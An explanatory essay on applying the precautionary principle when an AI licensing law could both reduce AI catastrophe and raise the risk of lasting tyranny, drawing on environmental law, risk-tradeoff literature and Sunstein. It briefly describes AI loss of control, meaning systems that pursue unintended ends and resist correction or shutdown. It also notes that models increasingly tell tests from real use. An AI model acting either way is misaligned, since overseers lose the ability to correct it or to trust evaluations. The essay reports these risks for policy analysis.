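# Precautionary reasoning when both AI and oversight powers carry catastrophic risk

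## What precaution means and what the two dangers are

Precautionary reasoning means acting against a possible harm before anyone has shown that it will happen. People reason this way when they buy fire insurance. Since the 1970s, legislators and diplomats have developed this idea into a legal doctrine, the precautionary principle, mostly to deal with pollution and dangers to public health.

The doctrine gets harder to apply when the measure against one disaster might help bring about another, as with advanced artificial intelligence. Some people fear that AI will cause a catastrophe if governments leave it alone. Others fear that the powers a government would need to prevent this could end in a tyranny that nobody can undo. It is possible to fear both. Suppose a legislature is debating a statute, referred to here as the example law, that lets one agency license large AI training runs (the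 long computations in which a developer forms a model out of data) and order them stopped. Someone who fears AI can vote for it on the principle of "better safe than sorry", and someone who fears the state can vote against it on the same principle. Each only has to think the disaster they fear is possible and very bad, even if they think it unlikely.

### The danger from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a somewhat wider definition that includes specialized models and the agents and robots that run on them, and it sets no threshold of model size or computing power. A law needs a threshold, though, and the example law bases its threshold on the size of the training run. Training-run size is an imperfect measure of capability because, according to *International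 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

The main catastrophes people fear from frontier AI are loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Mass-casualty misuse means that somebody uses a model to kill on a huge scale, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. That is a much weaker result than finding that the models would give such help. The tests have also become less reliable, since models now more often distinguish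 a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

The evidence is incomplete. The World Internet Conference report's writing group considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "insufficiently understood". Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. People who fear the state would add that acting early carries a worse risk, which is that the measure could work very well for whoever controls it.

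### Oversight powers and lasting tyranny

Oversight powers are a state's legal powers over AI development, and they vary widely in how much they let officials do. The mildest is compulsory disclosure, under which a developer must report what it is building and what its safety tests found, but may carry on working. Compulsory testing goes a little further by having officials or outside evaluators examine the model themselves. Under licensing, a developer may not begin until an agency agrees, so delay at the agency holds up the work. Control of computing hardware lets the state decide who may buy or run the specialized chips that training requires, which affects not only AI developers but also universities, cloud companies and anyone else who has enough of them. The most severe power is seizure, in which the state takes the models or data centers and so acquires the capability it set out to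 restrain.

The example law falls around the middle of this range. It requires a license to start a training run and allows a stop order during the run. This would be a large step for many countries. Bengio and colleagues found that in early 2026 most risk management at AI companies was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. The World Internet Conference examined the public arrangements of 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable ones for tasks such as reporting AI incidents and controlling how companies deploy their models.

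Lasting tyranny is unaccountable rule that its subjects can no longer end by any ordinary means, such as elections and court rulings or, where those fail, strikes, mass protest and soldiers' refusal to fire. These all work because a ruler needs the cooperation of many people, who can withhold it. If AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials, rulers might no longer need that cooperation, and people would then lose the usual way to end a dictatorship. The definition therefore excludes a bad government that voters can dismiss in four years and a brutal one that still depends on reluctant conscripts.

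An agency with the powers in the example law might contribute to lasting tyranny by refusing licenses to a government's rivals while the government's own projects go ahead. But AI could also help produce lasting tyranny without any oversight powers. The heads of a company with a commanding lead could use its models to take power, and so could a faction in the armed forces. The relevant question is therefore whether the example law makes lasting tyranny more or less likely than it would be otherwise. Researchers who study risk tradeoffs would call AI catastrophe the law's "target risk". If the law makes tyranny more likely, they would call tyranny a "countervailing risk".

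### From German air law to Wingspread

Disputes about precaution are largely about who has to prove what, and lawyers have standard terms for this. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The default is the outcome if nobody meets it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the default is acquittal, so jurors must acquit a defendant they think is only probably guilty.

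The precautionary principle began as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle". *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015) traces it to the drafting of air-pollution law in the 1970s. The Federal Immission Control Act of March 1974 became the basis of German clean-air rules. Its purpose clause covers both protecting against harmful effects on the environment and preventing them from arising (Umweltbundesamt, *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*). According to *Precautionary principle*, also from the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's federal environment office, German law already required the authorities to avert damage that they could foresee with reasonable probability. Precaution also let them act when knowledge of the damage, its likelihood or its causes was incomplete.

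The state can act on plausible or serious indications of a risk without being convinced that the risk is real. The burden of proof can then shift to whoever is causing the concern, who must refute those indications. The Umweltbundesamt acknowledges that precautionary laws also give the state a legal basis for encroaching on individual rights. In its original setting, precaution therefore gave officials power, among other things. That power was limited by proportionality, the requirement that the response fit the concern.

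The idea reached international politics with the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7 on a World Charter for Nature* (Sands and Galizzi, 2012) records that the resolution passed by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against. The charter's requirements become stricter as the danger increases. Activities that may disturb nature need an assessment beforehand. For activities likely to pose a significant risk, the burden of proof falls on the proponents, who must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. The default is refusal: "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". People should avoid altogether any activities that are likely to cause irreversible damage.

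In 1987, Bourguignon recounts, European ministers applied the idea to the North Sea, accepting that they might have to act against the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear" evidence of cause and effect. In 1990 they went further, at least for poisons that persist and build up in living things, and promised to act even where no scientific evidence proved a causal link.

The best-known wording is milder than any of these. In Principle 15 of the UN Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone measures against environmental damage. This applies only if the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and the measures are cost-effective, and states are to apply the approach only "according to their capabilities".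 Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group, wanted a stronger principle. In January 1998 it brought 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists to Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their complaint that existing methods gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove the damage afterwards. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and says the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". It doesn't mention cost-effectiveness or require the harm to be serious or irreversible. The participants also asked for an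 open and democratic process that would examine every alternative, including no action.

Rio and Wingspread have become the standard examples of a weak and a strong precautionary principle, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts them in this way. The weak principle holds that lack of certainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone measures against it, though a measure can still be rejected because it costs too much or would not work. The strong principle holds that an activity that might cause serious harm should be restricted until its proponent shows that it is safe, so inconclusive evidence leads to restriction. Strong principles can differ in the proof they require. The 1982 charter requires the proponent to show that benefits outweigh damage, which is easier than showing that the activity is harmless, the standard the Wingspread organizers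 described.

Applied to the example law, the weak principle answers the objection that nobody has proved AI will cause a catastrophe. It is just as useful to someone who wants to put an expiry date on the agency's powers but has no proof that the agency will ever abuse them. The strong principle leads to opposite results depending on what counts as the activity. If the activity is the training run, the developer may not start until it has shown that the run is safe. But the activity could also be the creation of the agency, and then the legislature may not pass the law until it has shown that the agency will not help to produce a tyranny. The Wingspread participants were thinking of toxic substances and damaged ecosystems, but they addressed "government entities" along with corporations and asked for precaution in "all human endeavors", so the second reading is a fair one. In *Beyond the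 Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used conflicts of this sort to argue that the strong principle forbids every option, including inaction.

### The European Commission's conditions

By then European institutions had been trying for some years to make the principle usable. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 had made it a basis of EU environmental policy without defining it, and governments worried that others would invoke it to keep out foreign goods. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out when officials may rely on the principle and what they must do when they use it. They must first have identified a danger, and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, must have left the risk too uncertain to determine. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk a society will accept.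 The Commission adds that deciding not to act can be a proper response.

If officials act, the measure must be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen. They should not aim for zero risk, and a total ban may be excessive, although the Commission concedes that a ban is sometimes the only response. Officials should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. They must also treat similar cases alike and keep the measure consistent with earlier ones in similar fields.

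The European Commission also requires a comparison of the likely good and bad consequences of acting and not acting, in both the short and the long term, with non-economic effects included. Neither the Rio nor the Wingspread wording quite does this, though Rio includes a test of cost-effectiveness and Wingspread lists "no action" among the alternatives. For the example law, the comparison must include what the agency might do to a country's politics as well as what an unlicensed training run might do to its population.

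The Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. Some products, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives, need approval before sale, and the law treats them as dangerous until the manufacturer shows scientifically that they are not. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to demonstrate the danger. Officials may shift the burden to the producer in particular cases, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule. The example law would put large training runs in the same position as medicines.

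The European Commission's communication also bears on the fear of state power. It describes precautionary measures as provisional but without a fixed end date. They last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high, which could be indefinitely. The Commission also notes that where EU institutions have broad discretion, judges check only for manifest error, misuse of power or a clear excess of authority. That may be adequate for a decision about beef exports, but an agency that decides who may build the most capable AI could do far more harm within those limits.

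Comparing action with inaction also requires a way to weigh one against the other. The Commission uses a rule from the EU courts that public health outweighs economic considerations. That rule was sensible for the disputes of the 1990s, which usually involved a possible disease on one side and lost sales on the other. The example law involves a possible catastrophe on both sides, and the rule doesn't settle which should count for more.

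## How reducing one risk can raise another

Health regulators have faced smaller versions of this choice for decades. After the mad cow scandal, regulators in England switched to disposable instruments for removing tonsils because they worried that reusable ones might pass the human form of the disease between patients. That risk was a statistical possibility that nobody had confirmed. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) reports that several hundred patients then bled excessively and one died. The regulators reversed the decision in less than a year.

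Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by the risk analyst John D. Graham and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. Its nine case studies, on subjects from estrogen therapy and elderly drivers to the global environment, precede Wiener and Graham's closing chapter, *Resolving Risk Tradeoffs*. Graham and Wiener judge a measure by its effect on total risk, so a measure that reduces its target risk is still a mistake if it increases other risks by more. Sunstein, who wrote the foreword, later argued against the strong precautionary principle on the ground that reducing one risk can raise another.

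### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener classify a countervailing risk by whether it is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

A risk offset occurs when a measure exposes the people it was supposed to protect to some of the original danger again. For example, regulators banned the artificial sweeteners cyclamates as a cancer risk, and consumers switched to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer too. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) takes this example from the book but criticizes the book's approach.

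In a risk substitution, the same people face a new kind of harm. For example, adding less chlorine to drinking water lowers the risk of some cancers but lets more microbes survive. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996) reviews a book that concludes the extra disease would probably outweigh the cancers avoided.

Recycling lead batteries is a risk transfer because it moves the danger of lead poisoning to people who work at or live near the smelter and breathe the lead it releases.

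Fuel-economy rules for American cars are the book's example of a risk transformation. The rules were meant to reduce pollution, but they also led to smaller cars, in which people are more likely to die in a crash. Rascoff and Revesz point out that the people who benefit from cleaner air and the people at risk in crashes overlap heavily, since people in cars breathe the same air as everyone else. The rules also cause offsets. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more, and new cars cost more, so people keep their old, less efficient ones longer.

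The example law could likewise have several of these effects at once. Some developers would keep their training runs just below the licensing threshold and add capability afterwards by other means. This would be an offset, because the public would then face dangerous models that no agency had examined. The agency could cause another offset by stopping a model that would have helped doctors contain an engineered disease.

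Other developers might move to a country without licensing. This would transfer any local danger, such as theft of the model by a nearby criminal group, to that country's residents. However, the distinction between offset and transfer hardly applies to loss of control, because an AI system that nobody can switch off threatens people in both countries.

Tyranny is a different kind of harm. If a government used the agency to entrench itself at home, the people the law was protecting from AI would lose their freedom, which would be a substitution. If the victims were mainly foreigners or people not yet born, it would be a transformation. The distinction matters politically because voters who would suffer under the tyranny have a reason to weigh it against the danger from AI, while voters who expect their own side to be in charge have much less reason to do so.

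### How common the tradeoffs are

A plausible story about a side effect is not evidence that the side effect is large. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, one of the earlier articles on the subject, accepts that many and perhaps most safety measures work without conspicuously shifting risk. Lofstedt and Schlag describe a later dispute in which Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner argued that several standard examples were weak, including the claim that banning asbestos brake linings would cause more road deaths, for which they found too little evidence. Graham and Wiener (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, replied that their critics' own data contained many tradeoffs worth attention, and that the critics had ignored a federal court's long discussion of the brake linings.

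Wiener (1998) had already conceded, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, that some claimed tradeoffs are "no doubt exaggerated". ("Iatrogenic" is the medical term for harm caused by treatment.) His example is the danger to workers who clean up toxic waste. Some estimates had counted the whole danger of the cleanup, when they should have counted only how much more dangerous it is than the jobs those workers would otherwise have.

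A tradeoff can also be real but too small to matter. Rascoff and Revesz recount that in 1999 a federal appeals court ordered the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider whether ground-level ozone, a pollutant that damages the lungs, also protects people by blocking ultraviolet light. The EPA judged the protection lost by reducing ozone to be negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner air, and proposed to keep its ozone standard.

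As with the cleanup workers, critics of the example law therefore need to estimate how much it adds to the danger of dictatorship, not just describe how a licensing agency could lead to one. Supporters likewise need to estimate how much the law reduces the danger from AI, because some of that danger would remain with the law in force.

### Why regulators overlook side effects

Graham and Wiener blame the neglect of side effects largely on how governments divide up their work. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) restates their explanation, which begins with agencies that have a single mission and sometimes lack the legal authority to look beyond it. Even officials who see the problem may not act on it. A senior Swedish civil servant told Lofstedt that risk tradeoffs were quite logical, but that a minister who wanted a chemical phased out would get the bill "whether it is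 completely sensible or not". Officials at an AI safety agency would have a similar incentive, because they would be blamed for a disaster caused by a model they had licensed, but probably not for what a government did with the agency's powers 15 years later.

Fragmented institutions make this worse because each knows only its own field. An AI agency would understand training runs, while judges and election officials would know more about abuses of power, and it might be nobody's job to combine what they know. Esty notes that Graham and Wiener hold Congress more responsible than the agencies, since Congress writes the narrow statutes and splits supervision of the agencies among committees.

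Narrow thinking is another cause. People give more weight to recent and visible harms, and a full analysis takes time and money. Esty's example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which aroused far more passion than the well-documented air pollution from burning coal. An accident with an AI model would similarly get more attention than a slow weakening of the courts. After a coup or a surveillance scandal, the dangers of oversight powers would get more attention than those of AI.

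The last cause is that some of the people affected have no part in the decision. A regulator hears from organized groups and can shift risks onto people who are not represented. For the example law, those people include future generations, who have a stake in avoiding both catastrophes. AI companies would still have a reason to warn of tyranny, because the warning could help them oppose rules they dislike for commercial reasons. Legislators might dismiss the argument because of that motive, even though the motive would not make it wrong.

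Graham and Wiener recommended that agencies assess all the important effects of a measure, and that courts be able to reject rules that ignore those effects. They also suggested a council of risk analysts to settle conflicts between agencies, but they opposed giving one agency the power to resolve every tradeoff, calling such an agency a "physician king", after Plato's philosopher kings. Esty thought this too timid and preferred Justice Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of experts with authority across agencies. Esty's position is reasonable on pesticides, but a body strong enough to weigh AI catastrophe against tyranny and impose its answer would itself be a concentration of power.

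### Comparing extinction with tyranny

Once regulators have identified the risks on both sides, they have to compare them. Wiener's 2020 essay lists the attributes that he and Graham consider relevant: probability, severity, the population affected, uncertainty, the type of impact, timing and fairness in who bears the harm. Most of these can be assessed for chlorinated water, because doctors have long records of both cancer and waterborne disease and can express both in deaths and years of illness.

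The probabilities of extinction and lasting tyranny are much harder to estimate because neither has happened. But there is somewhat more evidence about tyranny. Historians can study how often governments have abused emergency powers, although those governments depended on soldiers and clerks whom AI might replace. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control on a scale that threatened the species.

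Both outcomes are terrible, but estimates of their severity depend heavily on assumptions. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, discusses an estimate by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued a life lost in a very unlikely catastrophe at $50,000. Posner counted the 6 billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, another 6 billion in the future, which made human extinction a loss of $600 trillion. At the $7 million per life that the US government used for health rules, the loss of the living alone would come to $42 quadrillion, or 70 times as much. Wiener adds that both figures leave out what is special about losing humanity as a whole. Posner's method also has no obvious way to put a dollar value on a life that continues without freedom.

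The type of impact is probably the hardest attribute to compare. Extinction ends every life, whereas tyranny leaves most people alive but takes away their power to change how they live, and it might also involve a great deal of killing and torture. Many people would rather live under a dictator than die. They might choose differently if the dictatorship covered the whole world and lasted for thousands of years, and we have no common unit for measuring the two harms that could prove them wrong.

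Extinction harms everyone alive and prevents all later lives, so how bad it is depends on whether prevented lives count as a loss. A tyranny may begin in one country and add victims in every generation, so how bad it is depends on how much weight people give to the distant future. Tyranny also adds an injustice to the harm because it separates rulers from subjects, whereas extinction spares nobody.

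Comparing two risks can also mislead people about their options. *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering*, from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, criticizes advocates for weighing the risks of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) against those of unchecked climate change, as if nobody could also cut emissions. The word "risk" can also suggest that someone can calculate the odds. Both objections apply to a debate that offers only the example law or no oversight.

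### Airbags and risk-superior moves

Graham and Wiener prefer to resolve a tradeoff with a "risk-superior move", an option that reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Their best-known example of a tradeoff is the automobile airbag. Wiener's 1998 article cites US government figures, published in 1997, showing that driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers since the 1980s. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five lives saved for each child killed.

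Wiener plots the options on a graph, with protection against the target risk (adults dying in crashes) on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk (airbags killing children) on the other. A curve, the "risk protection frontier", joins the best combinations a society can achieve with its present resources and technology. Weakening or disconnecting the airbags would have been a move along this curve, killing fewer children but also saving fewer adults. A better design would move the whole curve outward, so that more adults and more children survived.

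According to Wiener's 2020 essay, the eventual solution combined requirements for children to ride in the back seat with airbags that adjust to the person in front of them. Unlike the airbags, the seating rule took no new engineering, which shows that changing how people use a technology is sometimes enough to reduce a risk.

Whether a move is risk-superior depends on what it is compared with. The new airbags were better for adults and children than the old ones, but a car with no airbags would have posed no airbag danger to children. Similarly, adding an expiry date or stronger judicial review to the example law might reduce the risk of both catastrophes, but still leave tyranny more likely than it would be with no law.

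### When the side effect is also a catastrophe

Airbag designers could improve their product because they knew how many children it had killed, but nobody can learn about human extinction this way. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that this inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty as such, is the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes. Adaptive regulation, in which officials revise a rule as evidence comes in, suits risks that people survive and can collect data on.

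Wiener attaches a condition to this argument. In 2020 he wrote that regulators must still assess "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs", in which precautions against one catastrophe make another more likely. His 2005 review gives several examples. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A war to disarm terrorists might help them recruit and create the chaos in which someone steals biological weapons. These examples are speculative, and Wiener introduces each with "perhaps", but the reasoning behind them is sound. People who want action against an unlikely catastrophe cannot consistently ignore a catastrophic side effect because it is unlikely.

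*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* applies similar reasoning to a proposal for a global government with the power to control dangerous technologies, and concludes that such a government would probably increase existential risk. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, also warn against judging a policy to avert one catastrophe in isolation. Their examples include vaccine research and inspections to prevent nuclear terrorism.

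Wiener's argument about learning also supports precaution against lasting tyranny, more strongly the further the tyranny reaches. If one country falls to tyranny, its people may have no second chance, but other countries can see what happened and change their laws. Wiener thinks societies can handle regional catastrophes through a mixture of prevention and learning. A tyranny over the whole world would leave no outsiders to learn from it, and in that respect it would resemble extinction.

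### Do tradeoff analysts count only the harms?

Rascoff and Revesz mainly object that analysts who study risk tradeoffs look for the harmful side effects of regulation and ignore the helpful ones, which biases their results against regulation. They give many examples of these helpful side effects, or co-benefits. Limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Artificial wetlands built to treat wastewater also provide habitat for wildlife and reduce flooding.

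They attribute the bias to the method's history. It became prominent in the United States during two periods of hostility to regulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republican victories in Congress in 1994. Opponents of a rule could use the method to lower the estimate of its benefits. Where the law forbade officials to weigh a rule's costs, opponents could argue instead that the expense would make people poorer and therefore less healthy. Graham and Wiener excluded this argument from their method because any government spending could have the same effect.

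Graham and Wiener mentioned co-benefits in 1995 but argued that they would be less common than side harms. They reasoned that organized groups can press officials to shift a risk onto people with no say, while no such pressure produces accidental benefits. They also expected officials who noticed an accidental benefit to ask for political support in return or to remove the benefit.

Rascoff and Revesz answer this argument convincingly. It covers only transfers and transformations, since a group would hardly lobby to exchange one danger to itself for another. A group that wants a rule has good reason to prefer one with co-benefits, because the people who gain from them may become allies. Officials also have little to gain from removing a free benefit, and often they can't. For example, an agency that sets stricter limits on sulfur dioxide cannot prevent the fall in greenhouse gases that comes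 with them.

Graham and Wiener make a stronger case when they reply that their method, properly applied, counts both. Wiener's 2020 essay cites passages in the 1995 book that call for this. In his 1998 article, he wrote that concern about side effects has "no political brand", since liberals worry about the side effects of dams and harsh prison sentences much as conservatives worry about the side effects of environmental rules. He also thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm.

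Lofstedt and Schlag think the accusation is partly true, because the book's case studies did concentrate on side harms, but unfair to the field as a whole. They add that regulators tend to exaggerate the benefits of their own proposals, which gives outside researchers a reason to look harder for the harms.

For AI, the most important co-benefit may be a lower risk of tyranny by a company, because the agency might stop a company from using its models to take power. The example law could then reduce that risk while making tyranny by the state more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of lasting tyranny without the law is 3 percent through a company and 1 percent through the state, and that the law changes these to 1 percent and 2 percent. The total falls from 4 percent to 3, but an analyst who counted only the side harm would report that the law had added a percentage point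 of risk. If the risk from companies had started at only 1.5 percent and the law had still cut it to 1 percent, the total would have risen from 2.5 percent to 3.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and even the direction of the effect on companies is debatable. Licensing might protect the largest developers from competition, because they can most easily pay for lawyers and withstand delays. The two dangers are also connected, since a government could license one friendly company and refuse its rivals in return for the use of the favored company's models, and the law would then strengthen both the company and the state.

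## Sunstein's argument that strong precaution forbids every option

A legislature faces a hard decision when a law would reduce one danger and increase another. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* treats such cases as a reason to reject the strong precautionary principle altogether. Sunstein objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", whereas other critics had complained that it wastes money or makes people less safe.

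### The argument

Sunstein takes the strong principle to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. A risk must have some scientific plausibility to count, but not much. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, unless someone shows that the step is safe.
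2. Every available step might cause serious harm, including leaving things as they are, and nobody can show that any of them is safe.
3. The strong principle therefore forbids every available step.

A legislature has to choose something, even if it chooses to do nothing, so a principle that forbids every choice cannot guide it. Sunstein later restated the argument in *Precautions & nature* (2008), calling the principle incoherent because it "condemns the very steps that it requires".

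If the legislature does nothing about AI, developers carry on training, which the strong principle forbids. This holds even if doing nothing is not itself a step, as someone might object given that the Wingspread statement, for example, is about activities. In theory everyone could comply if developers stopped voluntarily and the legislature passed no law, but a legislature can't vote for that outcome, and stopping might itself lead to deaths.

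### Arsenic, medicines and nuclear power

Sunstein uses most of his cases to support the second premise, which is a claim about the world. For example, the American limit on arsenic in drinking water was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. Each year, the stricter limit would cost over $200 million and save between 5 and 112 lives, or about $1.8 million to $40 million per life saved.

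Sunstein argues that the stricter arsenic limit might also cause deaths, even though it looks like the precautionary choice. Water companies might close because of the expense, leaving their customers to dig private wells. The head of the EPA said this had already happened in places where natural arsenic reached 700 parts per billion or more. He adds that expensive rules may make people poorer and so less healthy. Researchers have estimated one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million of regulatory spending, which would mean roughly 28 or 13 deaths a year from the arsenic rule. The rule would still do far more good than harm if it saved 112 people, but it would cause more deaths than it prevented if it saved 5.

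Sunstein doesn't endorse those estimates, but he only needs them to be believable because the strong principle applies to any believable risk. This is still the least persuasive part of his case because, as Graham and Wiener recognized, it counts against every expensive measure. The private wells are better evidence because they are a side effect of this particular rule.

Slow drug approval does harm by withholding a benefit. Long trials protect patients from dangerous medicines, but other patients may die waiting for one that works. People injured by a bad drug can usually be identified, but nobody knows exactly whom a delayed drug would have saved. The victims of licensing delays under the example law would be just as hard to identify.

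Nuclear power is the closest of these cases to the example law, because people can fear a catastrophe from either choice. A country that bans nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Sunstein acknowledges that a country could turn to solar power instead, but in 2003 he doubted that this was practical and affordable. Solar power has since become much cheaper. So whether every option is dangerous depends on which options are available, and that can change.

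Sunstein concludes that no society can be highly precautionary about every risk. He cites a finding that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious about mad cow disease. Even a country that says it follows the precautionary principle has to choose which dangers to apply it to.

### Five habits of mind

Sunstein argues that the strong principle forbids every option, yet many people find it useful. He grants that some use it strategically, such as European farmers who want to keep out American crops. But he thinks most people look at only some of the risks, and he describes five habits of mind that cause this. All five could mislead people on both sides of the argument about AI, though not always in the same way.

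*Loss aversion* means that people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. In experiments, people who had been given coffee mugs or binoculars valued them far more than people who had not. When people think about regulating a new technology, they notice the harm it might do more than the benefits they would lose by restricting it. Someone who fears AI may therefore overlook the diseases it could cure, while someone who fears the state may focus on losing today's freedoms and give little weight to the protection a new agency could provide. Sunstein adds that people worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. This probably makes AI seem more alarming than government, although a government that no longer needed human soldiers would be unfamiliar too.

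The *belief in a benign nature* is the assumption that natural things are safe and that danger comes from human interference. In one survey, 85 percent of toxicologists rejected the idea that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. The belief applies only loosely here, since data centers and government agencies are not natural. But people who fear AI can make a similar mistake by assuming that the world without it is safe, as can people who fear the state by assuming that an unregulated market is healthy unless officials interfere.

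The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, for instance, and lose interest as the memory fades. Sunstein notes that this is often sensible, because the past is usually a fair guide. But it is a poor guide to human extinction, which nobody has experienced, so people may rely on films or dismiss the danger completely. Dictatorships are much easier to remember, and a person who has lived under one may see another in any new agency. But most of the best-known dictatorships of the past century ended, which could lead people to underestimate the chance that a future one would last.

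*Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein cites an experiment in which people facing a painful electric shock or a fine focused on the outcome rather than its probability. Extinction and permanent tyranny are both frightening enough to have this effect, so a 1 in 10 chance of either may feel much the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance. Sunstein still thinks people should pay attention to unlikely disasters. He says a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths "deserves extremely serious attention", although the expected toll is one death.

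*System neglect* means failing to consider a rule's effects beyond the problem it was meant to solve. People who fear AI may be satisfied once the agency has blocked a dangerous training run, and not consider what a president could do with the power to block others. Those who fear the state may focus on defeating the law and overlook what a company with far better models than its competitors might do to elections and courts.

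A fear that comes from one of these habits can still be correct. A person may worry about earthquakes only because one was on the news, and still live on a fault line. A legislator can use Sunstein's psychology to understand why each side finds its own precautionary argument complete, but it is less useful for judging which side is exaggerating.

### Cheneyism and Snowdenism

Sunstein later applied the argument to state surveillance in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016), which describes a conflict between two precautionary principles. Supporters of widespread surveillance say that it is better to be safe than sorry when lives are at stake. Opponents demand precautions against the risks surveillance poses to privacy and liberty. The title refers to Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush, and Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents about American surveillance in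 2013.

Cheney is associated with the One Percent Doctrine, which says that officials should respond to a 1 percent chance of some terrorist threats as if it were a certainty. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a *London Review of Books* review of Sunstein's book of the same name, describes soldiers flooding Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 because of threats that were merely possible. According to the review, the security services had no way of ordering their priorities and "had to race off in every direction at once". This sounds more like frantic activity than the paralysis that Sunstein predicts for people who follow strong precaution. Officials can avoid paralysis if they forget that their own precautions are risky.

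The numbers in such a debate can support either side. In 2010 a critic of surveillance was troubled that security letters and warrants far outnumbered any plausible count of terrorists' supporters in the United States. Paul Rosenzweig replied that year, in *The Precautionary Principle*, that nobody should expect the two numbers to be equal. That is reasonable, since investigators have to look at some innocent people to find guilty ones. But unless officials set a limit on fruitless searches, no number of them would ever count against the program.

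Sunstein served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Snowden's leaks. In *Managing risks the right way*, an article for the *Korea JoongAng Daily*, he listed dangers that supporters of surveillance tend to leave out. A government that holds a lot of information may abuse it, "if not now or soon, potentially in the future". Journalists and their sources may become afraid to talk, allies may take offense, and customers may leave companies that cannot promise them privacy. He proposed a "Risk Management Principle" of weighing all of these risks together.

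In the 2016 article, Sunstein acknowledges that this is often difficult in national security, because officials may be unable to specify either the costs or the benefits. He offers four ideas to help, and each can be applied to the example law.

Break-even analysis is a way to calculate how large an uncertain benefit must be to justify a measure's costs. Suppose the example law lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *a* percentage points and raises the chance of lasting tyranny by *t* points. Suppose also that a legislator thinks tyranny would be *w* times as bad as the AI catastrophe. Ignoring other effects, the law breaks even when *a* = *w* × *t*. If the legislator thinks tyranny would be half as bad and expects the law to remove 1 point of AI risk, the law could add up to 2 points of tyranny risk and still be worth passing. If the legislator thinks tyranny would be twice as bad, the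 limit is half a point.

This is useful because it helps legislators see what they disagree about. But break-even analysis works best when one side of the equation is known, as when an agency knows what a program costs and asks how many attacks it would have to prevent. For the example law, *a* and *t* are both guesses, and people disagree about *w* for moral reasons, so more data may not settle the disagreement.

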